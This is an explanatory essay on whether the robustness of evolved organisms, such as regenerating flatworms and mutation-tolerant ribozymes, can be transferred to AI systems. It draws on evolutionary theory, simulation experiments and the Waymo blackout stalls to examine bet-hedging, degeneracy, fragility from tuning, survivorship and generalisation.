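# Can the robustness of evolved organisms be reproduced in artificial general intelligence?

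## What is claimed and what robustness means

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working, or to fail without disaster, when conditions change. Organisms are quite robust, sometimes even in conditions that none of their ancestors met, and many people credit natural selection for this. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are less consistently robust. Some computer scientists have therefore proposed studying how evolution produces robust organisms and giving the same property to machines, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the range of intellectual work people do.

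The freshwater flatworm *Dugesia japonica* shows why the idea appeals. Barium chloride blocks the channels that carry potassium through cell membranes, and in a weak solution of it a flatworm's head degenerates. Most worms then grow a new head that barium does not harm. In *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*, Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) kept 50 worms singly in such a solution. Some died, but most regrew their heads. After 23 days the researchers sequenced twelve of the regrown worms and found that only 132 of some 39,700 genes differed in activity from those of untreated worms. Flatworms are unlikely to have met barium often during their evolution, so *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body* argues that they have no ready-made response to it.

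On 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco, including many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that they can cross. This worked for hours. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At about 5 pm, the requests began to pile up, answers came late, and cars waited at intersections. Some stopped in the middle, and other drivers had to swerve round them (Fortune, 2025). Waymo suspended the service shortly before six. In a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) counted 829 of its cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, not all of them at dark signals. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove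 on by itself.

This comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Losing a head is a grave failure by most standards, and Kapsetaki and colleagues analysed only fully regrown animals, so their gene data cover only successful regrowth. The worms also had three weeks in a dark, quiet dish with no other demands on them, while a car at a junction has seconds. Flatworms are famous for regrowing lost parts, so they don't represent animals in general. The stoppage figures come from a company's own account to its regulator.

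Dead traffic lights should be a routine problem for the cars, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) noted, and the cars mostly handled individual ones without trouble. The weak point seems to have been the procedure for cars that were unsure what to do. Waymo had set it up early in its deployment, and it had worked in smaller outages, but it relied on few cars being unsure at once. The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, which probably made the problem worse.

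### The claim in four steps

Sussman (2007), in *Building Robust Systems*, argued from biology to software, and Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue from it to machine learning. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Evolved things cope with novel conditions.
2. Natural selection is the reason they cope.
3. The responsible mechanisms do not depend on living matter.
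4. AGI could have the same mechanisms, or people should require it to.

Each step can fail on its own. Organisms may seem to cope well only because we count the survivors. An invasive species, for instance, is by definition a newcomer that succeeded. Even where organisms do cope, selection need not have favoured that ability. A shell that evolved as a defence against crabs might also keep out a new poison by luck. Sussman conjectures that selection "probably" favoured having spare ways to do essential jobs, because only creatures with many such ways survive a changing environment.

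Even a mechanism that selection did build may depend on features that no computer has. A flatworm regrows its head with cells that can divide and turn into whatever tissue is missing. Sussman thought this obstacle could be overcome. He imagined electronic circuits made of universal blocks, each holding the code for every role, with unspecialised spares in the package, but nobody had built them. The last step of the argument combines a technical prediction that biology will help with a demand that AGI be robust. The two need different support, because someone can accept the demand while doubting the prediction.

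### Selection and training

Natural selection occurs because individuals differ, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants leave more surviving offspring than others in the conditions they live in. Those variants become more common. In the simplest case, with asexual organisms, a variant that makes up a share *p* of one generation makes up *p* × *w* / *w̄* of the next, where *w* is the average number of surviving offspring per individual with the variant and *w̄* is the average for the whole population. A variant that starts at 1 per cent of the population and leaves 10 per cent more surviving offspring than its rivals is in the majority after 49 generations. New variants come from mutation, which is random with respect to what the organism needs. Sussman compares the process to generate-and-test, a programming technique in which one part of a program proposes candidates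 and another accepts or rejects them without using information about how they arose.

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its behaviour. A big model has billions of them. Training starts from random values. A program feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones (the loss, *L*), and calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect *L* (the gradient, ∇*L*). It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so θ becomes θ − η∇*L*(θ), where θ stands for the parameters and η sets the step size. After many repetitions, developers usually stop training and put the network to use with its parameters fixed. Reinforcement learning scores the results of the network's actions instead of comparing its outputs with desired ones.

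Neither formula accounts for future conditions, since *w* counts offspring in the present environment and *L* measures error on the training examples. If either process produces robustness to unforeseen conditions, it does so as a side effect or because past conditions were varied enough to resemble the new ones. The two processes also differ in how they work. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help the organism, while gradient descent adjusts weights in a direction that reduces *L*. Selection acts on a population rather than a single network, as training usually does, and it continues while organisms live in the world.

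### Neighbouring terms

Sussman's engineering definition of robustness is acceptable behaviour over a larger class of situations than the designers anticipated. A person who has lost a kidney and suffers no obvious incapacity is robust in this sense. Biologists often mean something narrower. Pélabon, Agudelo-Cantero and colleagues (2025), in *Evolvability*, define robustness, also called canalisation, as the ability of developing organisms to remain unaffected by genetic or environmental disturbance, as when plants of the phlox family go on producing flowers with five petals. A flatworm whose head falls off in barium is not robust to barium in this narrower sense. It counts as robust only in the wider sense, which is the one at issue for machines.

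The worm does have plasticity, an individual's capacity to change its body or behaviour in response to its conditions. Learning is one form of plasticity. *Regenerative Adaptation to Electrochemical Perturbation in Planaria* (Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of the barium response, described the regrown head in terms of plasticity.

Evolvability is a lineage's capacity to produce useful heritable variation. Fish of the cichlid family have far more varied feeding structures than their relatives in the sunfish family, and Pélabon and colleagues report a suggested reason. A change in development let the upper and lower jaws in the cichlid throat move independently, so that one could change without spoiling the other. Biologists measure part of evolvability by dividing a trait's additive genetic variance (the variation that offspring inherit directly, whatever the context)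 by the square of the trait's average. Across 1,665 estimates for bodily form that Pélabon and colleagues compiled, the median is 0.23 per cent. This is the expected change per generation when selection on the trait is as strong as selection on reproductive success itself. At that rate a trait takes about 300 generations to double, whereas the flatworms needed three weeks. The calculation measures how much variation there is, but not whether it will be useful in future conditions.

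A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained or selected in and the conditions it now faces. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a driving program trained only on American roads and then used in Britain. They also point out that the standard mathematical account of supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) assumes that test cases follow the same distribution as training cases, so it excludes such shifts.

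Some shifts have known probabilities, but others involve Knightian uncertainty. This term, named after the economist Frank Knight, refers to uncertainty about events that nobody can list in advance or give probabilities to. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on risk analysis for advanced AI, separates two ideas that the term combines. Knight, writing in 1921, meant events that people can list but cannot give probabilities to. John Kay and Mervyn King's "radical uncertainty" (2020) is the harder condition in which people cannot conceive of all the events that matter.

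*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) gives an example of the kind of uncertainty Knight described. An agent repeatedly chooses between two levers that either pay or do not, and the rule that sets the chances is unknown and may be adversarial. An agent built to secure the best worst case does not switch to a lever merely because it has been paying more, since an adversarial rule could make that lever look attractive and then lower its payoff once the agent chose it. This protects the agent but also keeps it from learning anything. Even so, the possible outcomes, paying and not paying, are known from the start. Kay and King's example is the wheel, because nobody could have given a probability to its invention without already having invented it. An agent that plans for the worst outcome on its list cannot guard against one that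 is missing from the list.

### Individuals, lineages and life as a whole

Robustness can belong to an individual, such as a flatworm that regrows its head, or to a lineage, meaning an organism together with its line of ancestors and descendants. A lineage can be robust while nearly all the individuals around it die. Suppose an antibiotic kills all but one of a million bacteria, and the survivor carries a mutation that protects it. After twenty rounds of division, the population is back to about a million, all resistant, although the drug killed 999,999 of the original bacteria. Species persist through such losses, and life as a whole has persisted through several mass extinctions, although most species that ever existed are gone. The long survival of life is therefore poor evidence that any given species, let alone any given animal, will survive new conditions.

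People who rely on a machine mostly want that individual machine to be robust, such as the car they are riding in. A lineage that improves because its failures die off does not protect the people near those failures. Software adds another difficulty, because copies of a program share their weaknesses. Sussman called this monoculture and contrasted it with human populations, in which some people resist malaria.

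Successive versions of a product do form something like a lineage, in which engineers do the selecting. Waymo responded to the blackout by updating its whole fleet. But such repairs do not always work. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after they repeatedly entered construction zones. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the latest incident came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May.

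### Degrees of novelty

The claim that a system copes with unfamiliar conditions means little unless it specifies how unfamiliar they are. A known condition may return after an absence, like winter for a perennial plant or a single dead traffic light for a Waymo car. Known conditions may also occur in a new combination. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo cars faced dead traffic lights, traffic jams and slow answers from remote staff, all of which had happened before, but not together on that scale. Or a condition may be unlike anything in the system's history, as barium appears to be for flatworms.

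Success at one degree is weak evidence of success at another. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (2026) tested how fixed strategies performed when changes were made to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Performance varied widely with the class of change, and some strategies that did well under the original rules could fail catastrophically under altered ones. The paper classifies novelty differently, but the same caution applies here.

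Deciding how novel a disturbance is takes judgement. Barium may be new to flatworms even if a disturbance of their salt balance is not. In ten of the twelve worms that Kapsetaki and colleagues sequenced, genes linked to stress from heavy metals such as copper and cadmium were more active than in the other two. This hints that part of the response was old, but a comparison with only two worms is weak evidence. Novelty is also hard to judge for AI models trained on much of the internet, because outsiders can rarely check what the training data contained. The flatworms and the robotaxis faced different degrees of novelty, so these two cases alone cannot show whether organisms are more robust than machines.

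### What "transfer" can mean

Moving robustness from organisms to machines can mean copying a mechanism. Sussman favours degeneracy, in which different parts can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. The body gets energy from carbohydrates, fats and proteins by quite distinct routes, so losing one supply is not fatal. Redundancy, in which several identical parts do the same job, is cheaper and more familiar. Sussman wrote in 2007 that engineers sometimes build in redundancy but almost never degeneracy. For this kind of transfer, it does not matter whether a useful mechanism arose by accident or was favoured by selection, provided it works outside a living body.

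Engineers can instead run selection on machines by varying programs, testing them, keeping the better ones and repeating the process. They don't need to understand the resulting mechanisms or find them in an animal first. But for this to work, selection must be a cause of robustness, and engineers must be able to reproduce whichever features of natural selection made organisms robust, such as varied environments, large populations or long periods of time.

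The remaining option is to require robustness without specifying how to produce it. For example, California's order keeps the freeway ban in place until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action, but lets the company decide how its cars come to recognise a construction zone. This kind of requirement needs a test rather than a theory of evolution, and a test for construction zones is far easier to write than one for conditions that nobody has thought of.

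## Theory of how selection can produce robustness

Natural selection favours genes only for their present success, so a gene that might save the species in a thousand years gets no advantage from that today. Yet according to *Non-local competition drives both rapid divergence and prolonged stasis*, the immune system responds effectively even to synthetic molecules that never occurred in nature. Past selection cannot have adapted immune systems to those particular molecules.

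Theorists have several explanations of how such robustness can arise as a by-product. These explanations differ in how new the conditions can be before the by-product stops being useful.

### Bet-hedging

Bet-hedging means giving up some average success to reduce the risk of ruin in bad conditions. Selection can favor it because populations grow by multiplication. If a lineage multiplies by *w*₁ in one year, *w*₂ in the next and so on, after *n* years it has grown by a factor of *w*₁ × *w*₂ × … × *w*ₙ. The constant yearly factor that would give the same result is the *n*th root of this product, which is the geometric mean of the yearly factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the lineage with the highest average of ln *w* grows fastest in the long run.

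Suppose type A of a plant thrives in wet years and nearly dies out in dry ones, while type B does moderately well in both.

| | Wet year | Dry year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Size after ten wet and ten dry years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | × 3 | × 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.77 | 0.006 of its start |
| Type B | × 1.3 | × 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 190 times its start |
| One-fifth A, four-fifths B | × 1.64 | × 1.08 | 1.36 | 1.33 | 304 times its start |

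Type A has the higher arithmetic mean, but a wet year and a dry year, in either order, shrink its population to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times its original size. The same two years multiply type B's population by 1.69.

The arithmetic mean does correctly give A's expected size. If every year has an even chance of being wet, A's expected size after 20 years is 1.6²⁰, or about 12,000, times the starting number. But nearly all of that expectation comes from rare runs of mostly wet years. A finishes ahead of B only if at least 14 of the 20 years are wet, which has a chance of about 6 per cent.

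The table's last row shows a lineage in which every parent, whatever its type, produces one A for every four Bs. This lineage outgrows pure B even though its A members do terribly in every dry year, so producing some less robust individuals makes the lineage as a whole more robust.

All this depends on the members of a lineage sharing the same weather. If each plant had its own patch of ground, wet or dry independently of the others, about half of a large A population would prosper every year. The type as a whole would multiply by about 1.6, and A would win. Copies of one program share their weaknesses, so they are closer to the case of shared weather. The form of competition also matters. In one setting of the spatial model in *Specialization and Bet Hedging in Heterogeneous Populations* (2014), where organisms competed only indirectly, through limited resources, varied offspring gave no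 advantage and specialists came to dominate.

Bet-hedging also covers only conditions that recur. The product contains factors only for the kinds of year the lineage has lived through. If there has never been a frost, B grows by a factor of 1.3 a year whether or not a frost would kill it. Even a recurring danger has little influence if it is rare enough. If protection against frost reduces growth by 1 per cent every year, and a frost kills 90 per cent of unprotected plants, then protection increases long-run growth only if frosts come more often than about once in 229 years, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 229 times is about 0.1. With rarer frosts, the unprotected lineage grows faster in the long run, even though most of its members die when a frost comes. Selection for bet-hedging can therefore prepare a lineage for recurring droughts, but it offers no direct protection under Knightian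 uncertainty.

### Mutational robustness and hidden variation

Biologists distinguish an organism's genotype, its particular set of genes, from its phenotype, the body and behaviour that result. Canalisation keeps the phenotype stable. Fernández and Solé's *The role of computation in complex regulatory networks* describes a simulation of the genes that maintain the borders between a fruit fly's body segments. The model had 48 unknown constants, such as how quickly each protein decays. Many quite different settings still produced the fly's normal pattern.

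Tolerance of mutations brings little direct benefit, so it is not obvious why selection would favour it. If one offspring in a thousand carries a damaging mutation, a variant that prevented all the damage would leave at most about 0.1 per cent more surviving offspring. Heat, cold and random fluctuations inside cells, by contrast, affect every individual. Some theorists therefore think that selection mainly builds protection against these disturbances, and that this also protects against mutations because they upset the same structures. A molecule that folds firmly enough to keep its shape when hot may also keep it when a mutation replaces one of its building blocks.

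The idea of a neutral network partly explains how organisms can tolerate mutations and remain evolvable, even though selection cannot act on mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged. If every possible genotype is a point, and a line joins any two that differ by a single mutation, then a neutral network is a connected set of points that all have the same phenotype. A lineage can drift across it one mutation at a time without becoming less fit.

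An RNA molecule of 200 letters has 600 one-letter variants, since each letter can change to any of three others. If every member of a population has the same sequence, single mutations can reach only those 600. If the members have drifted to a thousand different sequences, single mutations can reach up to 600,000 variants, and some of these may do something new. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre and Bender, 2009) describes simulations of gene networks by Ciliberti and colleagues in which drift along one neutral network led to genotypes almost as different from each other as random ones. Biologists call the differences that build up this way cryptic, or hidden, variation. These differences have no visible effect until the environment or another gene changes.

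In *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme* (2011), Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner directly tested whether hidden variation speeds up adaptation. They used an RNA enzyme (a ribozyme) that cuts other RNA. It keeps working at 80 °C, so they expected it to tolerate mutations too. In each of ten generations, they introduced about one new mutation per molecule and kept the molecules that could still cut. They ran two lines this way, one with a chemical that destabilises folded RNA. By the end, fewer than 1 per cent of the molecules they sampled had no mutations, yet neither line's activity had changed significantly.

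The researchers then changed the chemical bond that the ribozymes had to cut. The original ribozyme could cut the new bond, but less efficiently. They took about ten trillion molecules from each of the two lines with hidden variation and from the original stock, which had no accumulated mutations, and selected all three populations for eight generations on the new task. The gap was widest at generation five. By then, activity had risen by an average of 19.5 and 15.5 per cent per generation in the two lines, against 2.5 per cent in the population from the original stock, so the two lines had adapted about eight and six times as fast.

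In the slower of the two lines with hidden variation, sequencing revealed a combination of four mutations that more than doubled the rate of the reaction on the new bond. None of the four had significantly improved activity on the old bond, and one had reduced it by a third. Many molecules already carried two or three of them before the task changed, though the researchers found none with all four. After eight generations on the new task, 23 per cent of the molecules in this line had all four, compared with 0.2 per cent in the line from the original stock. In the fastest line, the most successful variant could not cut the new bond by itself and worked only when active molecules were present.

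This experiment is good evidence that hidden variation can speed up adaptation. The mechanism requires no foresight because, as Hayden and colleagues put it, some of the variation was pre-adapted to the new conditions by luck. But the new task was close to the old one, and the ribozyme could already do it poorly. The experiment also compared populations with and without hidden variation that all descended from the same robust ribozyme. It did not compare a robust ribozyme with a fragile one, so the claim that robustness leads to hidden variation is supported more by theory than by this experiment.

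Later work suggests the effect is real but unreliable. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes a similar experiment in bacteria, in which hidden mutations in a fluorescent protein helped populations evolve a colour change from yellow to green. The protein Hsp90 helps other proteins fold and so conceals the effects of many mutations. When researchers inhibited it in yeast, the hidden variation this exposed sometimes improved growth and sometimes reduced it, according to *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability*. In *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019) evolved four related enzymes towards the same new function. One of them started out poorly but ended up much better than the others.

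Adaptation can also reduce robustness. Hayden, Weikert and Wagner (2012), in *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme*, found that a ribozyme population became less robust while selection moved it towards a new optimum, mainly because a less robust variant took over. Hayden and Wagner (2012), in *Environmental Change Exposes Beneficial Epistatic Interactions in a Catalytic RNA*, found that the helpful mutations they studied made the molecule more active but less stable.

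Selection does not always favour individuals that tolerate mutation. Krakauer and Plotkin (2002), in *Redundancy, antiredundancy, and the robustness of genomes*, note that such tolerance is common in species with small populations and low mutation rates, while large populations that mutate quickly can be extremely sensitive to mutation. A likely reason is that a mutant that dies at once does not pass its mutation on, and a large population can survive the loss. This solution would not suit people who want a single dependable machine, because it relies on individuals dying.

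### Redundancy and degeneracy

The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman and his colleague Joseph Gally argued that much biological robustness comes from degeneracy, in which parts with different structures can do the same job, rather than from redundancy, in which the parts are identical. Identical parts are more likely to fail together, since whatever disables one may disable them all. Whitacre and Bender give the example of a family of yeast genes whose proteins usually have separate roles during development but can do each other's jobs when the cell makes more of them. Organisms also use redundancy. For example, almost half the fibres of one type in the human optic nerve appear to be spares.

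Degeneracy partly solves the puzzle about the immune system. Whitacre and Bender (2009) point out in *Networked buffering* that each receptor on an immune cell can bind many molecules, and many receptors can bind the same molecule. A set of receptors broad enough to deal with past germs will probably include some that bind a molecule nobody has made before.

To compare the two designs, Whitacre and Bender built a simple model of a cell with 16 proteins and eight traits. Each protein could contribute to two traits and had ten units of capacity to divide between them, and four proteins could contribute to each trait. In the redundant version, proteins came in groups of four that could contribute to the same two traits. In the degenerate version, no two proteins could contribute to the same pair of traits, though they could have one trait in common. Both versions had the same total capacity.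 The program then deleted genes, let the remaining proteins redistribute their capacity, and checked whether the cell stayed within 5 per cent of its original fitness.

After 300,000 steps of this search, averaged over 50 runs, the degenerate cells had stayed fit under about 660 different combinations of deletions and the redundant cells under about 280. The designs differed more in evolvability, which Whitacre and Bender measured as the number of distinct phenotypes one mutation away from the neutral network. The degenerate cells had about 1,900 such phenotypes and the redundant cells about 90. Adding spare genes enlarged the neutral networks of both designs, but the redundant cells gained hardly any new phenotypes. At least in this model, then, a large neutral network is not enough for evolvability.

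The extra robustness comes from chains of substitution. Suppose one protein can serve traits 1 and 2, another 2 and 3, and a third 3 and 4. If trait 1 loses a contributor, the first protein can shift from trait 2 to trait 1, the second from 3 to 2, and the third from 4 to 3. Spare capacity at trait 4 then makes up for a loss at trait 1, although no protein serves both. Spare capacity in a redundant group cannot move to another group. To test this explanation, Whitacre and Bender let only proteins that shared a function with the deleted genes respond. The degenerate cells' advantage disappeared, and they concluded that about half of these cells' total robustness came from the longer chains.

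The model shows that overlap can help. However, its count of 1,900 phenotypes includes only those that fell below the fitness threshold, so it measures how many different ways a cell can fail. Whitacre and Bender reasonably treat this variety as raw material for innovation, but they didn't test whether any of it would be useful in a new environment. Their model includes only mutations that destroy a gene's function, none that create a new one. It also has a rule that moves proteins to wherever there is unmet demand. In a real organism or machine, something would have to detect the shortage and reassign the parts. They got a similar result with a model of a vehicle fleet, but it had much the same rules.

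Edelman called degeneracy "both necessary for, and an inevitable outcome of, natural selection", and *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* reports that he listed 22 examples, from the genetic code to human communication. The list is evidence that degeneracy is widespread, but not that selection favoured it because it makes organisms robust. Whitacre and Bender discuss how it could arise without selection for robustness. When a gene with several functions is duplicated by accident, each copy can lose a different function without harm, because the other copy still performs it. The organism then needs both copies, so selection keeps them even if their remaining overlap has never helped an organism survive. Whitacre and Bender speculate that selection for robustness may also help to preserve degeneracy where conditions vary.

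*Degeneracy* (Whitacre, 2009), an opinion paper, suggests that engineers rarely use degeneracy because cause and effect are easier to follow when each component has a single job. That is a real advantage, and a machine built from parts with overlapping functions would probably be harder to inspect.

### Tuning and fragility

Selection can also make a system more fragile. Carlson and Doyle, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, studied systems that design or evolution has tuned to perform well despite a known hazard. Their model is a forest on a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each either empty or holding a tree. A spark lands at random, more often in some regions than in others, and burns every tree connected to the one it hits. The yield is the share of sites that still have trees afterwards. A program starts with an empty grid and adds trees one at a time, always at the site that most improves the expected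 yield.

The program produces a dense forest with many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. More than 90 per cent of the sites can still have trees after an average fire. But a single tree growing in a firebreak lets the fire through. And if sparks start to land evenly across the grid, they often hit the large unbroken stands where sparks used to be rare, so large fires become more likely than small ones. A randomly planted forest is not sensitive to such changes, but its yield is much lower. The same tuning causes both the high yield and the fragility, because the program put firebreaks only where past sparks justified leaving sites empty.

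Carlson and Doyle's program calculated the effect of every possible spark, which natural selection cannot do. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) replaced that program with random mutation and competition among up to 1,000 small forests. They judged one type of forest, the "hares", by how much of each forest survived that generation's single spark, and the other type, the "tortoises", by average survival over all possible sparks, weighted by probability. Any forest whose yield fell below 0.4 died.

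The hares lost their firebreaks in the corner where sparks seldom fell. This left room for more trees, so the hares usually outcompeted the tortoises until a spark hit that corner and killed nearly all the hares. Zhou and colleagues reserved 50 places for each type so that neither could vanish, and the cycle of dominance and collapse repeated. Without the reserved places, one type took over within about ten generations, largely by chance, and if the hares took over, they eventually died out.

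Real selection resembles the hares' test more than the tortoises', because only events that happen can kill an organism. But when Zhou and colleagues gave the hares' test to organisms that mutated slowly, these behaved much like tortoises. Presumably a slowly changing lineage meets many sparks, including some rare ones, before it can lose its protection. Slow evolution might therefore preserve defences against rare dangers, provided the dangers return before the defences are lost. The pattern of sparks stayed the same in all these runs, so even the tortoises' success is not evidence of robustness to a new pattern.

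In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002), Newman, Girvan and Farmer argued that extreme fragility can be avoided with little loss of average performance. They gave large losses extra weight by scoring a fire that burns a share *s* of the forest as (1 − *s*)^α/α. Setting α = 1 maximises average yield, and lower values penalise large losses more. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, moving from α = 1 to α = −5 eliminated total losses and reduced the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.888. They warn that the reduction could be larger in other models. They also expect their design to cope better with gaps in firebreaks and changed spark patterns, because its largest stands of trees are smaller, but they did not test this.

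They left open whether evolution would produce such a cautious design. Bet-hedging theory partly answers this. As α approaches zero, their score becomes equivalent to the logarithm of what survives, and a lineage's long-run growth depends on the average of that logarithm. Selection should therefore favour some caution when disasters recur and strike all members of a lineage together, but if they strike individuals independently, it should favour the higher average yield and the fragility that comes with it.

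Zhou and colleagues call their forests a severe abstraction of biology, which leaves open whether organisms show the same pattern. Stromberg and Carlson modelled an immune system that adapts to the infections it meets over a lifetime. In their model, immunity can weaken in old age even if individual cells have not deteriorated, because the adaptation itself leaves the system robust in some respects and fragile in others. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed mathematically that networks with linear dynamics, whose responses are proportional to their inputs, cannot maximize both robustness and efficiency. Cells and brains are not linear, so the result may not apply to them, but it is a reason to ask what organisms give up in exchange for robustness.

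### Survivorship

The hares looked very fit until the rare spark came and selection removed them. Anyone who examined the grid afterwards would have found mostly tortoises and might have admired how well prepared they were. Selection always acts after a danger has occurred, so organisms alive today are evidence mainly of past dangers.

A species can survive many crises by luck, without being robust. Suppose that 1,000 species face ten unprecedented crises, and that each species has an even chance of surviving each one. On average, about one species survives all ten, but its chance of surviving an eleventh is still one-half. A biologist who studied only that species might mistake its luck for robustness.

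Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 species have a property that raises their chance of surviving any crisis to 90 per cent. After ten crises, about 3.5 of these remain, along with about one of the other 990. More than three-quarters of the survivors now have the property, so in this case the losses have made the group more robust. The survivors should get through an eleventh crisis at a higher rate than the original 1,000 would have, even if nobody could have predicted it.

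A varied diet or the ability to learn might help in many kinds of disaster, while a thick shell helps against crabs and perhaps little else. Selection can produce robustness to new conditions to the extent that they have something in common with old ones. For example, in the simulations in *Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008), populations adapted rapidly to new goals made up of subgoals they had encountered before.

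## Experiments on evolving populations, simulated and living

Theory suggests that a lineage's past can prepare it for new conditions that share something with past ones. Experiments can test how much the conditions must share, because researchers can control a population's history and then choose how far a new condition departs from it. Experiments with bacteria and mites cover far fewer generations than simulations, which can run for millions, but they don't depend on the assumptions about how genes work that simulations require.

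### Goals made of familiar parts

Parter and colleagues evolved two kinds of simulated organism. One was an electronic circuit of up to twelve NAND gates, each of which outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. A 104-bit genome specified the wiring. Each circuit had four inputs (*x*, *y*, *w* and *z*) and one output, and its fitness was the share of the 16 possible input combinations for which it gave the right answer. The other organism was an RNA molecule of 76 letters, and its fitness depended on how closely it folded into a required shape, such as the cloverleaf of a natural molecule.

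In the control runs, the goal never changed. In the other runs, which lasted 100,000 generations, it switched every 20 generations among a few goals with the same kinds of subgoal. One circuit goal was (*x* XOR *y*) OR (*w* XOR *z*), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The next goal might replace one XOR with EQ, which is true if the two inputs are equal. This changes the right answer for eight of the 16 input combinations, so a circuit perfect for the first goal scores 50 per cent on the second. For the RNA, the researchers replaced one of the cloverleaf's folded hairpins with an open loop, or the reverse.

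Within a few thousand generations, the populations with varied goals could recover from a switch quickly, often in a single generation and with only one or two mutations. The control populations needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations. However, only the varied populations had already faced these goals many times. The difference in recovery time therefore measures how well they were prepared for familiar conditions to return.

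Parter and colleagues also tested goals that neither group had met. Some of these combined familiar subgoals in new ways, and the varied populations adapted to them faster. When the researchers mixed equal numbers from both groups and let them compete, descendants of the varied populations took over in about 75 per cent of the circuit runs and 68 per cent of the RNA runs, where 50 per cent would mean no advantage. Other goals kept most of the old structure but included one unfamiliar subgoal, such as AND in place of XOR. The varied circuits won about 70 per cent of these contests, and their advantage grew with the difficulty of the goal, but the varied RNA had no significant advantage. When the researchers picked circuit goals at random, without the old structure, the two groups were equally likely to win.

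The benefit came from how the varied genomes responded to mutation. In the RNA, changing a single letter at certain positions could turn an open loop into a complete hairpin. In the circuits, a mutation in one part typically changed about 1 per cent of the other parts' outputs, compared with 4 per cent in the control circuits. A random mutation was therefore more likely to produce a large, orderly change that suited some goal of the familiar type.

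This route to evolvability differs from the hidden variation that helped Hayden and colleagues' ribozymes. In Parter and colleagues' simulations, the control populations tolerated mutations best and had the most genetic variety, yet they adapted more slowly. The populations that evolved under changing goals sat at the edge of their neutral network, near genotypes that suited the other goals, where many mutations change the phenotype. They were less robust to mutation but more evolvable, so robustness and evolvability need not increase together.

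The preparation also disappeared quickly. When Parter and colleagues stopped changing the goal and slightly penalised circuits with more than ten gates, the circuits that had evolved under changing goals lost much of their special structure within a few tens of generations. Circuits that could adapt easily usually had more gates than the current goal required, and selection removed the extra gates once their benefit no longer outweighed the penalty. Not every kind of variety helped. Switching between unrelated goals usually prevented populations from finding any good solution that could adapt quickly to both. Some pairs of unrelated goals had solutions only a few mutations apart, and populations evolved to alternate between them, but these populations generally adapted very poorly to new goals.

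### Overfitting by natural selection

A machine-learning model overfits when it matches its training examples so closely, including their accidental details, that it does worse on new ones. It underfits when it misses even the general pattern in the examples. Performing well on cases outside the training set is called generalisation.

*Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) describes one of the best-known formal links between evolution and learning, Valiant's 2009 theory, which treats evolution as a learning process with limits on time, population size and feedback. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) point out in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that an organism that does well across all its past environments has only adapted in the ordinary way. To show that evolution can generalise, an experiment has to include environments that the population has never met.

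Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) ran such a test in *How evolution learns to generalise*, using a simulated network of genes that switch one another on and off. The network turned a set of starting gene activities into an adult body, which the researchers drew as an insect with four parts, including front wings and antennae. Each part had two useful forms, such as wings present or absent. The researchers defined eight target bodies that combined these forms, but selected for only three of them, switching from one to the next at regular intervals.

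Each body's fitness was its match to the current target minus a cost for the connections between genes:

fitness = ½(1 + *P*·*S*/*N*) − *λc*

Here *P* lists the body's traits, *S* lists the target's traits, and *N* is the number of traits. *P*·*S* is largest when every trait matches, which makes the first term 1. *c* is the penalty for connections, and *λ* sets its weight. The basic runs had no such penalty.

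After each run, Kouvaris and colleagues froze the connections, gave the network 5,000 random sets of starting activities, and recorded which bodies developed. A network that had only memorised its past would produce just the three bodies it had been selected for, while one that had captured the general pattern would produce all eight. The generalisation error measured how far the bodies produced were from an even spread over the eight, so zero was a perfect score.

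When the target changed every two generations, the network settled on a single body that matched none of the three targets. This body was the best compromise because it had the most common form of each part. When the target changed only every four million generations, the network became fixed on the first target and could no longer adapt to the others. Both failures are forms of underfitting. At intermediate speeds, such as a change every 40,000 generations, the network produced all three targets and occasionally three of the bodies it had never been selected for. It did not produce all eight bodies at any switching speed.

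Even at a moderate speed, the network eventually overfitted. At first it got better at producing both the three familiar targets and the full set of eight. Later it kept improving on the familiar three while its generalisation error rose. Selection was still raising fitness in the environments that occurred, but it was making the network worse at producing bodies that might have been useful in others.

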